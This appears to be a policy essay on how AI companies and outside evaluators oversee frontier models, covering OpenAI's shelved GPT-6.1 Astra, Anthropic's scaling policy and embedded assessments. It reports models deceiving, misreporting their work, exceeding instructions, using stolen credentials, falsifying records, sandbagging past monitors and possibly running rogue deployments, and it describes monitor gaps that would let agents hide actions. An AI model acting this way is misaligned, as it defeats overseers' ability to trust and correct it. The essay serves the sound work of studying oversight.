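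Twenty-five days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Part of the evidence came from a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems when faced with very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI had at least turned its July failure into a new test, but it designed the test, ran it in a simulation and judged the result itself. A model that recognised the simulation might also have behaved better there than elsewhere.

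The strongest case for internal review is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its instructions without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI rejected a product that was better in some ways. No reported incident involving this model forced the decision, although OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny.

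OpenAI may have lost less by shelving the model than it seems, because it plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report, *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. It's unclear what the decision means for internal use. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the bar is particularly high for models released to users. This suggests that a model might be unfit for release but still acceptable for use inside the company.

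In each case in the table, the company itself made the decision.

| Decision | Main evidence | Length | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training for release, August | Hugging Face incident and early tests of Astra | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | A break-in at another company |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Its own models' unauthorised access | Several weeks | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's search |
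| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model's internet access | 11 days | A smaller escape that OpenAI caught |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests of honesty and obedience to limits | Indefinite | No reported incident with this model |

A pause after a break-in is much stronger evidence that a company can respond to harm than that it would have found the danger unaided. OpenAI's two successes that did not follow an incident both came from tests of a model it planned to release, when staff were looking for reasons to hold it back. The failures at both companies happened during testing or training, when staff were looking mainly at the results. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that pre-release review is not the weakest part of internal oversight.

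### The cases nobody discloses

Nobody outside these companies can calculate how often internal review fails, because the public does not know how many dangerous steps staff considered or how many they wrongly allowed. The public record omits dangerous experiments that researchers quietly dropped and breaches that nobody noticed.

Counts of disclosed incidents can mislead. If two companies each had 40 incidents, and one searched hard and published all 20 it found while the other barely looked and published four, the more careful company would appear five times as dangerous.

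OpenAI's count grew as it searched. In late July it described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The two counts may not cover the same kinds of activity, but anyone relying on the July statement would probably have underestimated the problem.

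Public knowledge of the successes is also incomplete. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Legal investigations may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Can a company bind itself?

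A company could promise in advance to stop, before commercial pressure or ambiguous evidence makes stopping harder. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it in February 2026.

The old promise was already conditional. GovAI points out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would have judged for itself whether the exception applied.

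Anthropic's main argument was that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since it might then have to pause or pay for very expensive protections.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on protections, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. The old policy had some success by this standard, because it got busy departments at Anthropic to cooperate on making its models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified all the effort.

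He thinks the next level of the old policy would have been unworkable. It seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, possibly within two years, and he sees no plausible way to do that without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could try drastic measures that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive soon.

Karnofsky also warns of a long "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that one kind of risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects others would mostly see a company that paused alone in that situation as raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral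 pause might someday be the best option, but he doesn't want to commit to one now.

This is a good argument against rigid technical requirements that a company writes years ahead, but a less convincing one against any promise to pause. If the evidence is likely to stay ambiguous for years, a company that decides case by case can always find a reason to continue, so an earlier promise would be most useful then. Karnofsky grants that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he thinks bad commitments do more damage than their supporters realise.

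GovAI's reviewers think dropping the public promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending the release would do the same. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

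The reviewers also note that Anthropic weakened a less prominent promise, which was to write an affirmative case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its new policy only recommends a similar argument, and at a higher threshold. The reviewers suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could still make, such as spending a minimum amount on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

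Even so, GovAI's reviewers came to view the new policy more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports.

The events of 2026 provide little evidence that a written promise decides whether a company stops. OpenAI had a written promise covering models at the Critical threshold. It paused some of its training, continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and cleared the model for release within a month. Anthropic had dropped its promise and still paused its riskier training environments. But both companies had just had break-ins and would have been under pressure to act anyway. A promise would matter more when nothing has gone wrong yet and a competitor is about to release a better model, and these pauses didn't test that.

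Karnofsky calls the stricter view of these policies "binding ourselves to the mast". The ropes held Odysseus because he had ordered his crew to ignore him when he begged to be untied. But Anthropic's leaders can change their policy with their own board's approval, and nobody outside the company can block the change.

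## What can outside reviewers find that insiders cannot?

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company's staff missed, because they don't share the staff's assumptions or need the project to go ahead. How much they find depends largely on what the company lets them see.

### Four kinds of outside review

Most outside reviewers have tested models through an interface, sending tasks over the internet and studying what comes back, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. This shows what the model can do, but not what it does on the company's own computers or who is watching it there. But once a model is public, outsiders can often test it this way without permission. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and did three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models.

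Testers need some inside information even to interpret their own results, since a model that fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may be holding back. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, AI systems also reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though this depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

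A reviewer of a risk report looks for gaps in the company's argument that its systems are safe enough. Some reviewers receive plenty of supporting material. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received Anthropic's unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. But for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can find a bad inference but could easily miss a false figure.

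A compliance check compares what a company did with what its safety framework or the law requires. Reviewers look at records such as test dates and signed approvals. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for such an audit every year. But a company with a vague framework can pass easily because it promised so little.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get almost the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually work in the company's offices. They can try to defeat a running safeguard and, if they succeed, ask the people who built it why it failed.

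| Kind of review | What reviewers see | What they can find | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through an interface | The model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour under test | How the company uses, monitors and contains the model |
| Reviewing a risk report | The company's argument and whatever evidence it shares | Weak reasoning and missing evidence | False or selective evidence |
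| Checking compliance | Records of tests and decisions | Broken promises | Risks that the rules don't cover |
| Embedded assessment | Working systems, staff and internal records | Faults in safeguards as they operate in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope, and later changes |

### How much confidence does a review deserve?

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose grade audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust:

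- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
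- AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. Brundage and colleagues do not think it is feasible yet.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

An auditor who relies on the company's statements can be misled even if every statement is true. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that, because of a gap, the monitoring did not cover the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. An AAL-1 auditor might have repeated the figure, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would have had a better chance of learning which activity the figure left out.

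Deeper audits presumably take longer, but their results can go out of date just as fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

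### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, attacking it in search of weaknesses, and found several that were previously unknown. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called one of these weaknesses "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

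Someone testing Claude through an interface could not have found these weaknesses, because they were in Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic's staff had the access they needed but missed them. The exercise is only one case, but it supports the idea that a new reviewer with deep access is more useful than a new reviewer without it or an insider who has it.

A second team can also help estimate how many weaknesses both teams have missed. Suppose a company's staff know of 20 weaknesses in a system, and outsiders working separately find 10, including 4 that the staff already knew about. The staff had found 40% of the outsiders' list. If they had also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 50 in total, and 24 of them are still unknown to both teams. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If both teams tend to notice the same obvious flaws, the true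 total is higher than this estimate.

The pilot covered only part of the monitoring system. METR's public account doesn't mention testing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries and human review that follow. The response to an alarm failed at OpenAI in June 2026, and a review that tested only the monitors might have missed that problem.

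METR has since red-teamed OpenAI's internal monitoring too. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) sums up the result as "more work left to do".

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident to find out what the agents had done and why. They had planned to spend two days there, but spent six after OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts. They also asked OpenAI how it had assembled the data they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

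The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine. People could not read all of this in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

The investigators could not query the model involved, so they couldn't put it back in a similar situation to test a theory about its motives. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which left them with less to check the transcripts against. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and they found techniques for falsifying the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

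The reviewers still learned that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored them worked. This matters for prevention because a company that thinks its agents are only trying to steal the answers might protect the answers and leave the scoring program exposed.

### Comparing four developers

An outside reviewer can examine monitoring at competing AI companies, whereas staff at one company can't inspect a competitor's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities and how they used and monitored AI internally.

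According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the four developers' internal agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", and might have had a motive for doing so. In a rogue deployment, agents go on working by themselves and nobody at the company knows about it. METR also found that some companies tracked their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others. A rogue deployment needs computers to run on, so a company that doesn't know who is using its computers would have trouble noticing one.

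METR published its warning in May 2026, two months before OpenAI understood that its agents had been coordinating on a message board. The incident makes the warning look reasonable, but it doesn't prove that METR's broader conclusion was right. METR hedged the warning with "plausibly", and it had only a month to cover four companies, relying partly on their own answers.

### Second opinions on Anthropic's risk reports

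Some of METR's most useful findings have been disagreements about what the evidence shows. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk might still have been very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so this kind of review can improve a company's reasoning even if it doesn't change a decision.

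METR had much deeper access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

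METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, it got only 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was.

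The estimate is relevant to Anthropic's threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress. The company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

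METR had seen the private version of the risk report and a lot of other internal data, so the disagreement seems mainly one of judgement. An outsider doesn't share a company's reasons for not declaring a threshold crossed, which makes a second opinion most valuable in close cases like this one.

### How to design an embedded assessment

The pilots were small, and the companies agreed to them case by case. Charnock and colleagues recommend a more regular arrangement. The table omits contract terms, one of their seven design choices.

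| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment; other areas | At least the first three, then wider |
| Access | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | On request, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
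| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Escalation | No formal route, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later also a government body |

Reviewers would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and detect harmful behaviour, and whether someone acts on alerts in time. They would also check whether an agent could escape its sandbox or obtain credentials it doesn't need. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of security controls, and companies may be reluctant to show outsiders exactly how they contain their agents.

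The alignment work would examine a model throughout its training, because testing only the finished model can miss behaviour that was visible earlier. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model might later stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them. Reviewers who had examined versions saved midway through training would know to look for this.

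One proposal would give reviewers employee-level access by default and require a company that refuses a request to tell them why. Reviewers need several sources because each can mislead them. Documents may describe a procedure that staff no longer follow, and staff may speak less freely when an outsider is in the room. Comparing documents and staff accounts with a live test makes errors easier to catch.

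Continuous assessment is the most expensive of the recommendations, but it lets reviewers test changes as they happen. Suppose a company changes its monitoring every week, and each change has a 2% chance of opening a serious gap. If the system has no gaps on the day of a review, the chance that at least one has opened is about 23% after three months and 65% after a year. US bank regulators already keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

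Reviewers who share an office with a company's staff for years may befriend them and grow reluctant to embarrass their hosts. Charnock et al. suggest that the reviewers' off-site colleagues should periodically check the findings. Where continuous review isn't possible yet, they would accept periodic reviews that last as long as the work requires, with extra ones after major events. Unannounced visits would show more of a company's ordinary behaviour, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting, a company laptop and supervised access.

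METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot does not describe a formal escalation route. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but if it had refused, METR would have had no agreed next step. Under the recommended arrangement, METR could have gone to the Responsible Scaling Officer and then to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it declines any others. Reviewers still could not stop a model, so even a developer that adopted every recommendation would remain at level 3 of the five levels of shared oversight.

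### Weak tests

Outside reviewers, like insiders, lack ways to measure some properties of AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on a test when told to, without alerting even monitors built to catch this. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outside reviewers who ran the same tests would probably have been misled too.

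Better access helps reviewers catch more bad behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that monitors caught 80% of it on average when they could see a model's reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not. Even with that access, monitors missed one case in five, and the advantage will shrink if models learn to control what they write in their reasoning.

### Too few reviewers

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 weeks of full-time work to answer one main question at one company. Continuous reviews of monitoring, security and alignment at every leading developer would take far more work, and evaluation organisations might have to move staff away from pre-release testing of models. Standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates the visit would save some time. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme to increase the number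 of auditors without lowering quality.

Because of the shortage, METR did or helped with all the pilots above. If it has a blind spot, every company it reviews may get the same false reassurance. A second organisation with different methods would therefore probably add more than another METR team.

### Leaks and legal risks

A reviewer with an employee's access can learn company secrets. Companies worry that this information will benefit competitors, and some of it could also help people misuse AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, logs of what reviewers open, limits on what they take away and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Under those rules, a reviewer might be less of a risk than an engineer who can join a competitor immediately. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, since the company doesn't have to send credentials for its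 most sensitive systems over the internet.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean that members of the public have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. A second reviewer with the same access could check that judgement without making the secrets public.

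Legal risk may also discourage companies from inviting reviewers in. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might fear a similar order. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by not commissioning one.

### Access that comes too late

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is a serious gap because the public uses the final version. When testers find a weakness, the developer usually changes the safeguards, and the change may not work or may create a new weakness. Tests of an earlier version can't show whether the final changes worked, so the public has only the developer's word that they did.

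Embedded reviewers could test repairs as engineers make them, which would remove some of the rush before a release, but they would still need access to the finished version and enough time to attack it. A company could promise not to release a model until outside testers have checked its final safeguards, or at least publish which changes nobody outside has tested. Without such a promise, it can release the model on schedule, before the testers finish.

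## Can outside reviewers stay independent of the company they review?

A company can influence even honest outside reviewers by choosing them, paying them, limiting what they see and controlling what they publish.

Suppose ten honest reviewers read unclear evidence differently, and each independently has a 20% chance of accepting a particular unsafe system. A reviewer picked at random would accept it 20% of the time. But about 89% of the time, at least one of the ten would accept it, and a company that knew how each reviewer was likely to judge the system could choose that one.

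Payment can compromise reviewers' independence, mainly because they hope for another contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Reviewers who take no money still depend on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

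Limits on reviewers' access are hard for readers to notice, because a report can accurately describe everything the reviewers saw and still omit a system they didn't see. A company that controls publication can also remove unwelcome findings before the report is released.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much reviewers' independence matters comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

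The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed the auditors' incentives:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technical teams re-measured the pollution at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

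Under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported only 7% of particulate (soot and dust) readings as above the limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the difference probably has more to do with incentives than with the auditors' character.

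Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the heaviest polluters. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it's hard to separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or the re-checks.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

I expect the result to hold for AI in direction but not in size. AI evaluators are often nonprofits with a reputation to protect, and nobody has accused them of inventing results. They are more likely to err by not pressing a question or by resolving a doubtful case in the company's favour.

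Errors in AI reviews are harder to catch than errors in pollution audits, where a second team could measure the same chimney a week later and compare the figure with a legal limit. Two competent reviewers of an AI system could disagree about whether a risk is acceptable without either being careless. Re-checks would still work for narrower tasks, such as repeating a test on a saved version of a model or reading a second sample of the same transcripts.

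Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random and a regulator who could punish a plant after a bad report. Most AI reviews have neither. The fall in pollution is therefore the result least likely to carry over to AI, since a truthful report may change little if nobody can act on it.

### Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic chose Faculty and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

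Anthropic has been open about the problem. According to CNBC (2026), it said it was paying because the work was urgent, that no standards existed for access or reporting, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture can also supply many people quickly, and it's large enough to survive losing one client.

Accenture's interest in the partnership's success may matter more than the fee, because an alarming report about Claude could hurt sales for both companies. This puts Accenture in a position closer to Arthur Andersen's at Enron than an ordinary audit fee would. If Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators covers Faculty, Anthropic can influence its first embedded evaluator in all four ways.

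### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November provide much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Assessor | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions; limits on the use of staff statements |
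| METR | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | A report on released models only, after OpenAI requests redactions |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to study how they work inside | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

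The agreements contain some good protections. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. METR sets its own priorities within the run it examines. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

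The restriction on Transluce seems the most damaging. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. If it had studied the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in under this rule, it could have reported its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not to the public.

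OpenAI also has a say in who reviews it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company approves each member of the team. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen reviewers for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable as long as it doesn't reject them for being too critical.

Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. He also notes that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

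### What employees can tell a reviewer

Apollo's researchers can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

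Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a serious alert. If the alert is in the records Apollo can see, Apollo can report the problem without relying on the engineer. If not, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing claim, and asking might reveal who made it. The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but a reviewer could deal with those by asking the company for a response and printing it beside the claim, as a journalist would.

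OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These assessments are short first trials, so the terms may well improve.

### The dismissals

The restrictions on conversations with staff look worse because of firings at OpenAI that CNBC had reported a few weeks earlier, in October. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

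OpenAI disputed their characterisation. It said that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be largely true. The employees may have broken a written rule by telling evaluators something they thought the evaluators needed to know. Without the evidence behind the dismissals, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the answer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. He may not be a neutral witness, but an engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs would have good reason to be cautious around a reviewer. A company could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell reviewers and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

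After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

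Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

In at least one earlier review, the outside evaluators couldn't independently disclose the company's redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports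 that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary.

Pressure can affect a review even when the company has no veto over it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their separate report on the Hugging Face incident after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that developers might stop inviting outside evaluators in after serious incidents. Neither group is known for going easy on AI companies, and METR took no payment for the work. If they felt this pressure, other reviewers probably will too.

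In September evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and they argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet the condition on other business. OpenAI's agreements partly meet the condition on control of findings but fall short on access.

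The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should make its report easier to compare with others.

### What secrecy justifies

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep information from competitors and attackers, but readers of a review may need that information to judge the risk. For example, if a safeguard works only because of a particular training method, a reviewer can't fully explain the safeguard without describing the method.

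Secrecy justifies vetting reviewers, making them work on company devices and removing technical details from what they publish. It also justifies delaying publication while engineers repair a flaw. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. The delay needs a deadline, or a company could hold back a report by never finishing the repair. Security researchers often give software companies about 90 days.

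Other restrictions would hinder reviewers more than they seem to. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. An observer can stop a reviewer from copying files, but should leave the room during interviews. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would make it hard to repeat METR's comparison of four developers, and there are too few evaluators to give each company its own. An evaluation organisation could protect most of the same secrets by keeping a separate team for each company.

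I can't see how secrecy justifies changing a conclusion or hiding the fact that a redaction was important.

### Choosing reviewers and paying them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets fairly strict rules for the outsiders who review the company's risk reports. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review and their superiors can't have one either, nor can they have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

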